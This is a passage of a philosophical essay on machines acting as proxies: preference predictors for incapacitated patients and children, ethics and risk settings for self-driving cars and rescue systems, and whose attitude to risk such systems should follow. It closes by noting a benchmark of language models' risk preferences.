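Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler proposed for the PPP. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless a surrogate objects, or a strong default that only compelling reasons can override. A predictor could also settle disagreements between relatives or decide alone. The objections affect these roles differently.

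| Objection | Evidence for a human proxy | Tie-breaker | Sole decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the wrong kind of reason | Weak, because the proxy can weigh it against what she knows | Stronger, because it settles the matter | Strongest |
| It does not understand the patient | Weak if the wish is clear | Serious, because ties often involve unclear wishes | Serious in unfamiliar situations |
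| The patient would not want this kind of prediction | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| The decision belongs to her relatives | Applies only if they feel bound by the prediction | Applies in part | Applies fully if she has relatives |
| She never authorised it | Little force beyond consent to use her data | Applies | Applies fully |

A model needs more than good average accuracy to break ties between relatives. For example, the husband and parents of S, the young woman in a vegetative state, disagree about artificial feeding. Relatives are more likely to disagree when the evidence is mixed, and a model may also be less accurate for those patients. Earp and colleagues quote Nikola Biller-Andorno and colleagues, who think a P4 should demonstrably outperform surrogates before anyone uses it to question their judgements or resolve their disputes. Researchers should test the P4 on patients whose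 relatives disagree.

### A patient with no relatives

Suppose again that Ruth is alone in a strange city, with a court-appointed guardian and no known wishes. The objection from family relationships no longer applies, and a PPP may offer the only evidence of what she would want. Jardas and colleagues think predictors are most valuable and least objectionable for patients like her. Funer and Hempeler mention a proposal to give an algorithm the authority to decide when there is no legally authorised surrogate.

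The first claim is more convincing than the second. If 70 per cent of women like Ruth would refuse a ventilator, the guardian should know that, but the other 30 per cent would want one. The guardian can weigh the figure against Ruth's prospects and any sign of distress, and can wait if a friend might still turn up. She can make the decision herself, without putting a machine in charge, even though Ruth has no daughter. The prediction may also be less reliable for Ruth than for other patients, because people without relatives or friends may be poorly represented in the surveys and leave fewer records.

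### A daughter who disagrees

Now suppose that Ruth's daughter is at the bedside. A well-tested P4 gives a 90 per cent probability that Ruth would refuse the ventilator, and her daughter thinks she would accept it. To see what the conduit view implies, suppose the daughter is right 68 per cent of the time, whichever choice Ruth would make, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The probability that Ruth would refuse is then

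(0.9 × 0.32) / (0.9 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68) ≈ 0.81.

Her disagreement lowers the probability from 90 to 81 per cent, so a strict conduit would still refuse the ventilator. If the P4 had given only 70 per cent, the same calculation would give about 52 per cent, little better than chance. The best Swiss model was about 70 per cent accurate overall, so doctors would have little ground for overruling anyone based on a predictor at that level.

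The calculation treats the daughter as another instrument, but doctors can ask her for reasons. She might say that Ruth changed her mind last week, in a conversation missing from the model's data, and that should outweigh the prediction. She might say that she cannot bear to lose her mother, which is understandable but is not evidence of what Ruth wants. If she can say only that she knows her mother, whether her view should prevail over the prediction depends largely on whether Ruth appointed her and how much leeway Ruth wanted her to have. When patients appoint a proxy, doctors should therefore ask how much leeway they want the proxy to have.

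Some critics of the P4 worry that relatives would feel obliged to prove the machine wrong, or would find a single numerical answer hard to resist. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction could help show whether they are acting on their own needs. They would also let families ignore the P4, unless the patient wanted them to use it. That is reasonable while nobody has shown that it works. If it became very accurate, ignoring it would be harder to defend, just as a daughter who must make the choice her mother would have made could not justify refusing to read a relevant letter from her.

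### Children

A predictor for adults who have lost capacity can usually draw on some of their earlier wishes. Because young children have never been autonomous, a predictor for them would have to estimate what they will want when older. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) considers such a tool, the Paediatric Personalised Patient Preference Predictor (P5), which nobody has built.

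Their main example is Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure caused by treatment for leukaemia. Her doctors expect her to die within months without a heart transplant, but she refuses one and wants to go home. The example is based on a real patient, Hannah Jones, who later changed her mind and had the transplant. At 18 she said she was glad she had.

Wilkinson and colleagues reject the argument that a P5 could have justified operating at once by revealing what the older Hannah wanted. An adult's earlier wishes can have authority over her treatment after she loses capacity because she has a stake in what happens to her then. The older Hannah, however, did not exist yet, and might never exist if Hannah refused the operation. Her predicted views could be evidence about Hannah's best interests, but they could not count as a decision made on Hannah's behalf.

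One of the main arguments for using predictors with adults is that a P4 only has to improve on relatives' guesses about what the patient would choose. This argument does not carry over to children, because their doctors usually rely on best interests rather than on such guesses. Even if a P5 were 80 per cent accurate, Wilkinson and colleagues find it hard to say whether it would be better than the judgement of parents and doctors. A child could also grow up to be glad of a bad decision, such as not being vaccinated, because she had come to believe that vaccines are harmful.

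It is also unclear which future self to predict. A person may see the same treatment differently at 18, at 40 and near the end of her life. The treatment may also shape the preference, if patients come to identify with whatever was done or to regret whichever option they took. As with the Harborview tests, researchers could learn these later views only from survivors.

Wilkinson and colleagues think a P5 is most promising for adolescents who lack full capacity now but should gain it later. If an adolescent already has capacity, they think a prediction could help her reflect, but they leave open whether it could ever justify overruling her. They advise against using a P5 for children who will never have capacity. Stephen Dawson was one of these children. Justice McKenzie's test did not reveal his choice, and a model trained on other children could not have revealed it either.

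Even in Hannah's case, a correct prediction might not have justified forcing her to have the transplant. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that being allowed to refuse may have helped her change her mind. If her doctors had operated against her will, she might have stayed opposed, and the prediction that she would be glad of the transplant could have been false.

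## When the decision falls on other people

If Ruth's daughter refuses the ventilator, Ruth is the one who dies. Healthcare proxies mainly make decisions about the patient's own body, which is a large part of why the patient's wishes count for so much. But many machines make decisions that put people other than the user at risk, including self-driving cars, Millar's main example outside medicine.

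### Steve and the tunnel

Steve is riding alone in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs into the road and trips, blocking the entrance. The car cannot brake in time, so it must either continue and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill Steve. Only milliseconds remain, so the car has to follow instructions that somebody gave it earlier.

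Millar treats this case like Jane's. If Google's engineers had programmed the car to protect Steve whenever the car was not legally at fault, it would act on Google's behalf. But Steve might believe he ought to risk his own life for a child, and the program would then override him in a matter of his own life and death. Millar concludes that the choice belongs to Steve, because his life is directly at risk and the manufacturer's is not. He says designers should explain the choice to users and ask them to make it in advance. Millar considers it paternalistic to leave Steve out of the decision even if the program matches his wishes.

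In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Millar calls the tunnel problem an end-of-life decision for the driver. Doctors let patients decide whether to have chemotherapy or CPR, and he sees no reason to give engineers more power than doctors. He expects reasonable drivers to choose differently from one another. A very old driver might always sacrifice herself for a child, and a devoted animal lover might hit the wall to spare a deer. He does not want designers to ask drivers about every possible crash, because that could hold back a technology that prevents deaths overall.

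### Whose choice it is

Millar's argument is strongest in the deer case. If the animal lover is riding alone, hers is the only human life at stake, and a carmaker that made her car hit the deer for her own safety would be paternalistic. The argument is weaker in the child's case. Millar gives Steve the decision because his life is at risk, but the child's life is at risk too, and she hasn't been consulted.

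Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was within that person's legitimate sphere. A speed limit outside a school stops Steve from driving as fast as he likes, but it is not paternalistic if its purpose is to protect the pupils. Anyone who calls a mandatory crash setting paternalistic therefore has to show first that the choice was Steve's to make.

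A rule requiring every car to swerve would not be paternalistic, because it would protect the child and not Steve. He might fairly object that nobody may sacrifice him without his consent, but that is not a complaint about paternalism. A program that always protects him could be paternalistic if he would rather die than kill a child.

This suggests that we should treat the two options in Steve's choice differently. Choosing to die for the child resembles a capable patient's refusal of a ventilator, since Steve is giving up something of his own. Patients have no power comparable to letting the car kill the child. Someone with kidney failure can refuse dialysis, but she cannot have surgeons take a kidney from the child in the next bed. Millar's argument therefore supports an option to sacrifice oneself much better than one to sacrifice somebody else.

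Even self-sacrifice is not Steve's decision alone if his daughter is in the back seat. Protecting himself may sometimes be acceptable. Many people think that nobody has a duty to die for a stranger, and few would blame a driver who failed to steer into a wall. But forgiving a driver's split-second reaction is different from giving him authority to plan it. The rules for healthcare proxies also guard against conflicts of interest. If Steve's setting also decides what happens to the child in the road, he is poorly placed to choose it, because he survives only if she dies.

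Thoma describes a better argument for letting users choose, which she calls liberal neutrality. When reasonable people disagree about a moral question, governments and companies should avoid imposing one answer, and they can do that by letting individuals decide for themselves. This works well for religion, where people mostly live with the results of their own choices. In the tunnel, however, letting Steve decide would impose his answer on the child.

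### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes how a car might behave if its user could set a dial to one of three modes. In altruistic mode, the car puts other people's lives before its passengers', and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode, it counts all lives equally and minimises deaths. The table shows what the car would hit in three kinds of crash, where hitting the wall kills its only passenger.

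| The car has to hit | Altruistic | Impartial | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians or one passer-by | The passer-by | The passer-by | The passer-by |
| One pedestrian or a wall | The wall | Either, by a preset rule or at random | The pedestrian |
| Several pedestrians or a wall | The wall | The wall | The pedestrians |

The passenger's life is not at stake in the first crash, so Contissa and colleagues do not let her dial setting affect which strangers die.

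In a real crash, the car would have only probabilities to go on. Contissa and colleagues therefore also propose a continuous dial, which divides a total weight of 1 between the passenger's life and a third party's. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the course with the lower result. Suppose Steve gives his own life a weight of 0.6 and other people's 0.4. Swerving has a 50 per cent chance of killing him, and going straight on has a 90 per cent chance of killing a pedestrian:

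- swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- straight on: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

The car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 per cent, going straight on would score only 0.28, and the car would drive at her. With equal weights, it would still swerve at that risk, because swerving would score 0.25 and going straight on 0.35.

If Steve gave his own life a weight of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare him any risk of death above about 5 per cent. Contissa and colleagues doubt that such a setting would be legal, and think each legal system would have to limit how selfish a setting could be. They also expect selfish users to pay higher insurance premiums.

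A legal limit is sensible, but adopting one means accepting that the value of the child's life is not simply up to Steve. The premiums are less satisfactory. They might discourage some selfish choices and would help compensate bereaved families, but they would also let wealthy passengers buy priority over pedestrians.

Contissa and colleagues think the dial would also let passengers use the legal defence of necessity, which may already excuse a human driver who stays on course because swerving would kill him. They argue that it may also excuse a passenger who chose egoistic mode, since his own life is at stake. But the defence usually requires a present danger, and Steve might have set the dial months earlier.

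### The case for mandatory settings

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would be bad even for the people who chose them. They think drivers would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself and everyone ends up worse off. The table illustrates this with two riders, Anna and Ben, using invented numbers for each rider's risk of death per million trips.

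| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car minimises harm** | Anna 2, Ben 2 | Anna 4, Ben 1 |
| **Anna's car protects Anna** | Anna 1, Ben 4 | Anna 3, Ben 3 |

If Ben's car minimises harm, Anna can reduce her risk from 2 to 1 by choosing the selfish setting. If his car protects him, she can reduce it from 4 to 3. Each of them is safer with the selfish setting whatever the other does, so they both choose it and face a risk of 3 each. They would have faced 2 each if both cars minimised harm. Every switch to the selfish setting lowers that rider's own risk by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

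In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović summarises Gogoll and Müller's argument that even people who started with the generous setting would eventually notice selfish drivers taking advantage of them and switch to the selfish one. Gogoll and Müller therefore want governments to require a single setting that minimises harm to everyone affected, probably through an industry standard for manufacturers. Thoma adds that Anna and Ben could each endorse such a rule for their own reasons, so it need not conflict with liberal neutrality.

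The argument depends on the numbers. If switching to a selfish setting lowered Anna's risk by 1 but raised Ben's by only 0.5, each would face a risk of 1.5 when both were selfish, and there would be no dilemma. Selfish settings do the most damage when a car kills several people to save one. In the tunnel, one person dies either way, so counting deaths alone does not settle the choice between Steve and the child. Realistic probabilities often would, because a passenger with a seat belt and airbags is more likely to survive hitting a wall than a child is to survive being run over. A car that minimised expected deaths would then swerve.

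Gogoll and Müller's argument also appeals most directly to people who ride in cars. Anna accepts a limit on her own car because she gains from the limit on Ben's. Someone who always walks has nothing to give up, and selfish settings only endanger her. Her case for a mandatory rule is simpler and probably stronger, because she wants protection from risks other people impose on her.

Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He expects personal settings to be mostly selfish, objects that mandatory ones take a moral decision away from individuals, and argues that both treat people merely as means. He would give cars no rule for choosing one human life over another. An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry took a similar position in 2017. He quotes the commission as saying that human lives must not be "offset" against each other, and that a state which prescribed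 the correct choice would be acting "in a very paternalistic manner".

The charge about means does not fit the tunnel case very well. A surgeon who takes a healthy person's organs needs that person's body, but Steve would be just as safe if the child were not there. Killing her without her consent is still a serious matter. The larger difficulty is that a car without an ethics setting still has to do something. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it kills the child. By Millar's test, that default is an answer to a moral question even if the engineers never meant it to be, just as an ICD has to be either on or off after surgery. One merit of the default is that nobody has ranked the people in the car's path, but it will tend to favour riders whenever the alternative is hitting a wall.

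### What people say they want

The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, ran the first poll on the tunnel problem in June 2014. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that just over 110 readers answered, 93 of them men. Sixty-four per cent wanted the car to go straight on and kill the child. Asked who should decide, 44 per cent chose the passenger, 33 per cent lawmakers, and 12 per cent manufacturers or designers.

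In Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014), the readers' reasons followed the same lines as the philosophical debate. More than half of the reasons for letting the passenger decide appealed to her freedom to make life-and-death decisions. People who preferred lawmakers wanted impartiality, democratic legitimacy or consistent rules. Among those who would kill the child, the most common reason was that the child was at fault for being in the road. The poll is weak evidence of public opinion because it was small and Millar's article, which invited readers to vote, argued that drivers should choose.

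In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked instead whether people would buy the cars they approved of. They ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in total. In the first, 76 per cent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.

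We would expect this gap from Gogoll and Müller's argument, but participants were reluctant to accept their solution of having the government enforce sacrifice. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a rule meant to save lives could cause more deaths than it prevented if it kept people in more dangerous cars for longer.

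In one of their results, which matters especially for Steve, just 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger when swerving would save only one pedestrian. The strong support for self-sacrificing cars came from cases where many more people would otherwise die.

Later studies have only partly repeated these findings. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed convenience samples of 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan. In each country, the most popular setting for all cars was also the most popular for a car to buy. British participants favoured saving the most lives, with 55 per cent choosing it for all cars and 46 per cent for their own. Japanese participants favoured saving pedestrians, with 55 per cent choosing it for all cars and 57 per cent for their own. The two choices diverged when participants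 imagined a young relative who would often ride with them. Then 57 per cent in Britain and 40 per cent in Japan wanted a car that saved its occupants.

Interest in buying a driverless car was lower in both countries when the settings were mandatory. At first, 74 per cent of the British and 82 per cent of the Japanese participants said they were likely to buy one. With the most popular mandatory setting for buyers in each country, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent. Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that offering a choice would sell the most cars and might therefore save the most lives. But they asked the first question before describing any crash settings, so some of the fall may have come from thinking about crashes in detail rather than from losing the choice.

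A newer study, *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, again found a significant difference between the designs people endorsed and the cars they intended to buy. The conflict may be milder in ordinary traffic, where cars distribute small risks and almost never face certain deaths. In a representative German survey using interactive pictures of traffic situations, Krügel found that people were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

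People may also dislike having a machine make the decision at all. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments with 523 participants in total, one about sacrificing a pedestrian and one about sacrificing the driver. In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. But all these surveys measure attitudes to imaginary crashes, and attitudes cannot show that a passenger has the right to choose for a pedestrian.

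### Rules and robotaxis in 2026

A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must submit a safety case, a documented argument that their system is safe enough. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning on the road. Canada still has to put the rules into domestic law.

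This standard leaves Steve's case open, because a competent and careful driver could hit either the child or the wall. German law is more specific. A 2021 act on driverless vehicles requires an accident-avoidance system that puts human life above everything else and does not weigh one life against another by personal characteristics. The act was meant to move these vehicles from trials into regular operation, according to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. The Bundestag's research service describes Germany as a pioneer in legislating for automated driving.

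A German car is therefore not allowed to spare the child because she is young, but the act does not specify whether it should spare her or Steve. The ethics commission's report went further in its ninth rule, which states that cars should not sacrifice pedestrians to save their occupants. The act also seems to rule out the animal lover's setting, since her car would have to protect her life before the deer's. Millar's charge of paternalism looks right only in this case.

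*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) found comparatively little discussion of such dilemmas in industry reports. One exception is Nuro, which has stated that a driverless vehicle with no passengers can put the safety of people above that of its contents. This is the easiest case, because there are no occupants to put at risk. No carmaker appears to sell anything like an ethical knob.

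Many people who use driverless cars do not own them. *Goodness behind a wheel* notes that such cars already operate in some American cities, and the best-known are robotaxis, which passengers hire for a single trip. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the UN forum amended about 90 existing regulations to cover automated vehicles, including those without traditional driver controls. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination, but the company has already determined how the car will behave in a crash, so she can only choose whether to ride in it.

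A company could add a crash setting to its app, but a passenger on a ten-minute ride would have every reason to choose the selfish option and little reason to think about it. Gogoll and Müller's problem would then arise with each booking. The company would do better to tell her, before she gets in, how the car weighs her safety against other people's, because informed consent requires information as well as a choice. It should publish the same information for pedestrians, who cannot opt out by ordering a different taxi. The company also sets this behaviour for its whole fleet, which may change how much risk is reasonable on any one trip.

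## Whom the machine acts for: user, maker or public

Ruth's daughter acts only for Ruth. She may misjudge what Ruth would want, but she knows whose wishes she is trying to follow. Ten thousand cars running the same software have ten thousand owners, one manufacturer, and a regulator that answers to everyone on the road. Thoma uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of which of these people a machine should act for.

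Thoma divides those a machine might act for into two groups. Low-level agents are the people who would have faced each decision without the machine, such as a driver or a rescue coordinator. High-level agents, such as designers and regulators, can set the behavior of many machines at once. A driver decides what to do about one person stumbling at the roadside, while a manufacturer has to consider every trip on which one of its cars will meet such a person.

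A machine can act for its user even if she has no control over it. Its designers could fix its settings to try to match what users would want on reflection, much as a surrogate using substituted judgment tries to follow what the patient would want. An ethics setting is therefore only one way to build a low-level proxy.

Often both groups would want the same design, as when a common rule made both Anna and Ben safer. Thoma's LSE blog post *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) gives the example of finding the driving styles that are safest when self-driving cars interact. But Thoma argues that the groups can disagree even when no car affects any other, because a risk that seems too great to take once can seem worth taking many times.

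### Expected value and risk aversion

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A 50 per cent chance of £300 has an expected value of 0.5 × £300 = £150. A risk-neutral person always takes the option with the highest expected value, so she prefers this gamble to a certain £100. Someone who takes the £100 is risk-averse about money.

Economists often explain this choice by pointing out that an extra pound is worth less to people who already have more. In a talk on the moral proxy problem, Thoma illustrates this by treating the value of money as its square root. The certain £100 is then worth 10, and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √300, or about 8.7. Taking the £100 therefore maximises expected value, measured by what the money is worth to the person.

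That explanation does not work for lives if the third life saved matters as much as the first. Someone may still prefer a certain rescue to a gamble that would save more people on average, which Thoma calls pure risk aversion. The standard approach to designing artificial agents rules out this preference, because designers write a function that scores outcomes and then program or train the machine to maximise the expected score. Thoma thinks that designers seldom acknowledge this commitment, and that it is substantial because many thoughtful people are risk-averse about lives and do not seem irrational or immoral.

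Some decision theorists agree that such people can be rational. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) describes a theory in which each person decides how much weight to give a benefit she will get only with probability p. A risk-neutral person gives it a weight of p, while a cautious person might give it p².

### One choice and many

In Thoma's rescue case, an automated coordination centre must send its only team to one of two accidents. The team can save one person for certain at Accident 1. At Accident 2, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and a 50 per cent chance of saving nobody. The expected number saved at Accident 2 is 1.5, so a risk-neutral centre sends the team there. A coordinator who uses Buchak's risk function, p², values the gamble at only 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 lives, so she chooses Accident 1.

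In the lane case, a self-driving car is approaching someone who is stumbling at the side of a dual carriageway. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in a car coming up from behind. Its passenger is safe either way. Staying in lane gives 0.003 expected deaths and changing lanes gives 0.002, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma expects many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two.

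A designer makes the same choice for many machines at once. The table shows the results if each outcome is independent of the others. The safe policy always chooses Accident 1 or stays in lane, and the risky policy always takes the other option.

| Choices | Average under the safe policy | Average under the risky policy | Chance that the risky policy does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rescue | 1 saved | 1.5 saved | 50% |
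| 100 rescues | 100 saved | 150 saved | about 0.04% |
| 1,000 lane choices | 3 deaths | 2 deaths | about 27% |
| 100,000 lane choices | 300 deaths | 200 deaths | about 0.01% |

Over 100 rescues, the risky policy does worse only if it succeeds 33 times or fewer, since 33 successes save 99 people. Thoma puts the chance of this below 0.5 per cent, and it is actually about a tenth of that. For the 100,000 lane choices, she compares both policies with a total of 250 deaths. The safe policy has about a 0.14 per cent chance of causing fewer than 250, slightly above her upper limit of 0.1 per cent. The risky policy has about a 0.7 per cent chance of causing more than 250.

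Thoma concludes that a high-level agent would be unreasonably cautious to choose the safe policy. A coordinator who chooses Accident 1 does not make the same mistake, because she will probably never face such a choice again.

Thoma also considers a version of the rescue case in which Accident 2 offers only a 34 per cent chance of saving three people. She uses it to make the cautious choice more appealing, but it also shows a limit to her argument. The expected gain is only 0.02 lives per rescue, so after 100 rescues the risky policy has about a 46 per cent chance of doing worse. It would take about 27,300 rescues to be 99 per cent sure that it did better, and few rescue services will face that many dilemmas of this kind. A maker with a small fleet is in a similar position, as the figure for 1,000 lane choices shows. Risk neutrality is therefore almost certain to do better for a high-level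 agent only if the agent makes enough choices, given the size of the advantage in each.

Some users also make the same kind of choice many times. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) observe that many people would refuse a single coin toss that paid $1,000 on heads and cost $750 on tails, but would be more willing to accept 100 such tosses. If an AI agent makes thousands of small decisions for one person, she may want it to be nearly risk-neutral too. Thoma allows for this and limits her claim to choices that are rare and serious for the individual.

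The lane case is a weaker example of risk aversion than the rescue case. A driver who used Buchak's p² would still change lanes, because squaring roughly doubles the weight of both small risks without changing their order. To prefer staying in lane, she would need an exponent of about 480 instead of 2. People who would stay in lane may have another reason, such as reluctance to move a danger onto people who were safe. That objection concerns how the deaths come about, so it still applies if the choice is repeated 100,000 times.

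### The case for each side

Thoma's most promising argument for acting for users appeals to liberal neutrality, because reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, as they do about other moral questions. In the rescue and lane cases, a common rule would make a cautious user's machine take a risk she would refuse, without improving her odds as it would in Anna and Ben's case. Thoma therefore argues that anyone who favours ethics settings should also favour risk settings.

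Thoma's other arguments concern the user's position. If we hold users responsible for what their machines do, they can fairly ask for designs that make sense from their point of view. Users are also closer to the harm, because they decide to deploy the machine, may have to supervise it, and may see someone die and have to live with the memory. Thoma thinks it is a considerable burden to feel responsible for a machine without having any control over it.

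But the risky policy would almost certainly save lives, and designers control many choices at once. A designer who makes every car cautious out of respect for its owner has to disregard about 100 extra deaths in every 100,000 encounters. If we hold designers responsible for those deaths, they too can ask for a design that makes sense from their point of view.

Thoma does not choose between the two sides, because each answer has a serious drawback. If machines act for users, more people may die. If they act for makers or the public, they will sometimes do what people would reject even on reflection, and companies and governments will control decisions that individuals used to make. A machine also cannot simply act for everyone. Users and designers could negotiate a compromise, but they would first have to agree whether they were deciding about one rescue or a hundred.

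Liberal neutrality seems weaker in these cases than Thoma suggests. Neither the car's passenger nor the rescue coordinator is in danger, so they have even less claim to make the choice than Steve had in the tunnel.

### Shared errors

The near-certainties in the table depend on the outcomes being independent, so that good and bad luck cancel out. But machines running the same software make the same mistakes. Suppose the cars' software uses a crash risk of 0.1 per cent for changing lanes, but the true figure is 0.2 per cent. Changing lanes would then kill about 400 people in 100,000 encounters, while staying in lane would kill about 300.

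If there is a 10 per cent chance that the estimate is wrong in this way, the risky policy has about a 10 per cent chance of killing more people than the safe one, and adding more cars will not reduce that chance. Its expected number of deaths is still lower, at 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 400 = 220, so a risk-neutral designer would choose it. But she could no longer argue that it was almost certain to save lives, and a more cautious designer could reasonably keep the cars in lane until tests had ruled out the error.

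Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that automated systems are often correlated, and mention the sudden crashes in financial markets dominated by high-frequency trading. Makers may therefore have a reason for caution that drivers lack, because a flaw in the software affects the whole fleet and not just one car, as a driver's poor judgement of distance would.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

The conflict would matter less if users, thinking impartially, would accept the risky policy. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi proposed testing principles by asking what people would choose if they did not know their position in society. In Harsanyi's version, each person assumes she has an equal chance of being anyone.

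In the lane case, the person at the roadside and the two people in the other car are at risk. Someone equally likely to be any of the three has a 1/3 × 0.3% = 0.1 per cent chance of dying if the car stays in lane, and a 2/3 × 0.1% ≈ 0.07 per cent chance if it changes lanes. In the rescue case, if there are four victims, someone equally likely to be any of them has a 25 per cent chance of survival if the team goes to Accident 1 and a 37.5 per cent chance if it goes to Accident 2. Even in the 34 per cent version, her chance is slightly higher if the team goes to Accident 2, at 25.5 per cent.

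Risk aversion makes no difference here, because each person either lives or dies, and even the most cautious would choose the better chance of living. Only someone who adds up the victims and worries about the total would find the safe policy attractive. For risks to third parties, this argument for the risky policy seems better than Thoma's, because it applies to a single choice and is based on the interests of the people in danger.

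It does assume equal chances. Buchak also uses a version of this assumption, which *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (Weithman, 2025) argues is untenable. Rawls judged principles by how they treat the worst-off, but that would not help here because somebody may die under either policy. Real people also know something about their own positions. Someone who drives every day and never walks beside a road has little to gain from cars that change lanes. The victim at Accident 1, whom the team could certainly have saved, may not be consoled to hear that she would have accepted the gamble before she knew where she would be.

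Buchak herself draws a different conclusion from the veil. She argues that people behind it should be cautious, and that society should therefore give more weight to the interests of the worse off. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that, when outcomes are uncertain, her method can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences. In the rescue case, for example, a coordinator who is cautious about totals, applying p² to the number of survivors, picks Accident 1, although everyone behind the veil would pick Accident 2. In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that making a risky choice for another person is closely related to distributing benefits and burdens among people.

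### Whose attitude to risk a proxy should follow

In medicine, the person at risk is usually the patient. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma describes a patient with two possible treatments for a life-threatening condition. Treatment 1 will certainly shorten her life by two years. Treatment 2 has a 10 per cent chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise does not shorten it. Treatment 2 has the lower expected loss, 1.8 years, but either choice seems reasonable.

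Thoma distinguishes three rules for a proxy who knows the patient's attitude to risk: the proxy may apply any reasonable attitude, including their own; must apply one fixed attitude, such as risk neutrality, to every patient; or must defer to the patient's attitude. Substituted judgment points to deference, because what patients would choose depends on their attitude to risk as well as on the outcomes they value. According to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, Nicholas Makins argued in 2023 that doctors, too, should take patients' risk attitudes into account.

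Human proxies may not defer in practice to what they think the other person would choose. Thoma cites a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what others would decide were largely unrelated to the decisions they made for those others. Nor were people consistently more cautious when deciding for others. If surrogates in hospitals behave similarly, studies of how well they predict patients' answers are a poor guide to the decisions they would make.

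Buchak holds that a proxy who does not know the patient's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, a driver who discovers that the back seat belts in her carpool are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Thoma suggests that designers could use this rule for machines that act for users but have no risk settings.

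Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that the rule covers only the harm of exposing people to losses, not the harm of depriving them of gains. A financial planner who is more cautious than his client lowers her chance of a loss, but also her chance of a much better return. In their view, treating the loss as more important already assumes strong risk aversion. The rule also requires agreement about which outcome is worst. In Ruth's case, refusing the ventilator avoids the risk of a long life without language, while accepting it avoids almost certain death, so either choice could count as the cautious one.

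### A rule for many patients

Hospitals also make rules that cover many people. Suppose a hospital has to write a rule for 10,000 incapacitated patients who face Thoma's two treatments. The patients would lose 20,000 years of life in total if they all got Treatment 1, and about 18,000 if they all got Treatment 2. If the results are independent, the chance that Treatment 2 does worse is about 0.01 per cent, the same as the chance that the risky policy does worse over 100,000 lane choices.

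Even so, it seems wrong to impose Treatment 2 if the hospital knows that these patients would have refused the gamble. About 1,000 of them would lose 18 years each, and the other patients' gains would not compensate them. So the hospital's control over many decisions does not imply that it should maximise the total.

The hospital can avoid the problem by specifying whose attitude to follow instead of which treatment to give. It could require that each patient receive the treatment she would have chosen. The American Medical Association's code does something similar with substituted judgment. The code guides a great many decisions, but under it each surrogate is a proxy for one patient.

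This solution does not work when patients compete. If two people need the last bed in intensive care, the hospital cannot defer to both. A policy-maker who decides which treatments to fund also has no single patient to follow, and Thoma suggests that the policy-maker's duty to defer may be weaker. Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, which are years of life weighted by health, and maximise the expected total. This method is risk-neutral, whatever the patients' own attitudes to risk.

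The same distinction applies to machines. A nursing robot that decides when a symptom justifies an uncomfortable test could follow its patient's attitude to risk. The rescue centre and the self-driving car must weigh different people's lives against each other, so a high-level rule is easier to justify for them.

### Risk settings in AI systems

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured how nine language models handle risk by asking them to choose between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with even odds. They raised the guaranteed number to find the amount at which each model stopped gambling. A risk-neutral model would switch at about 9.5 tokens, and a more cautious one would switch at a lower amount.

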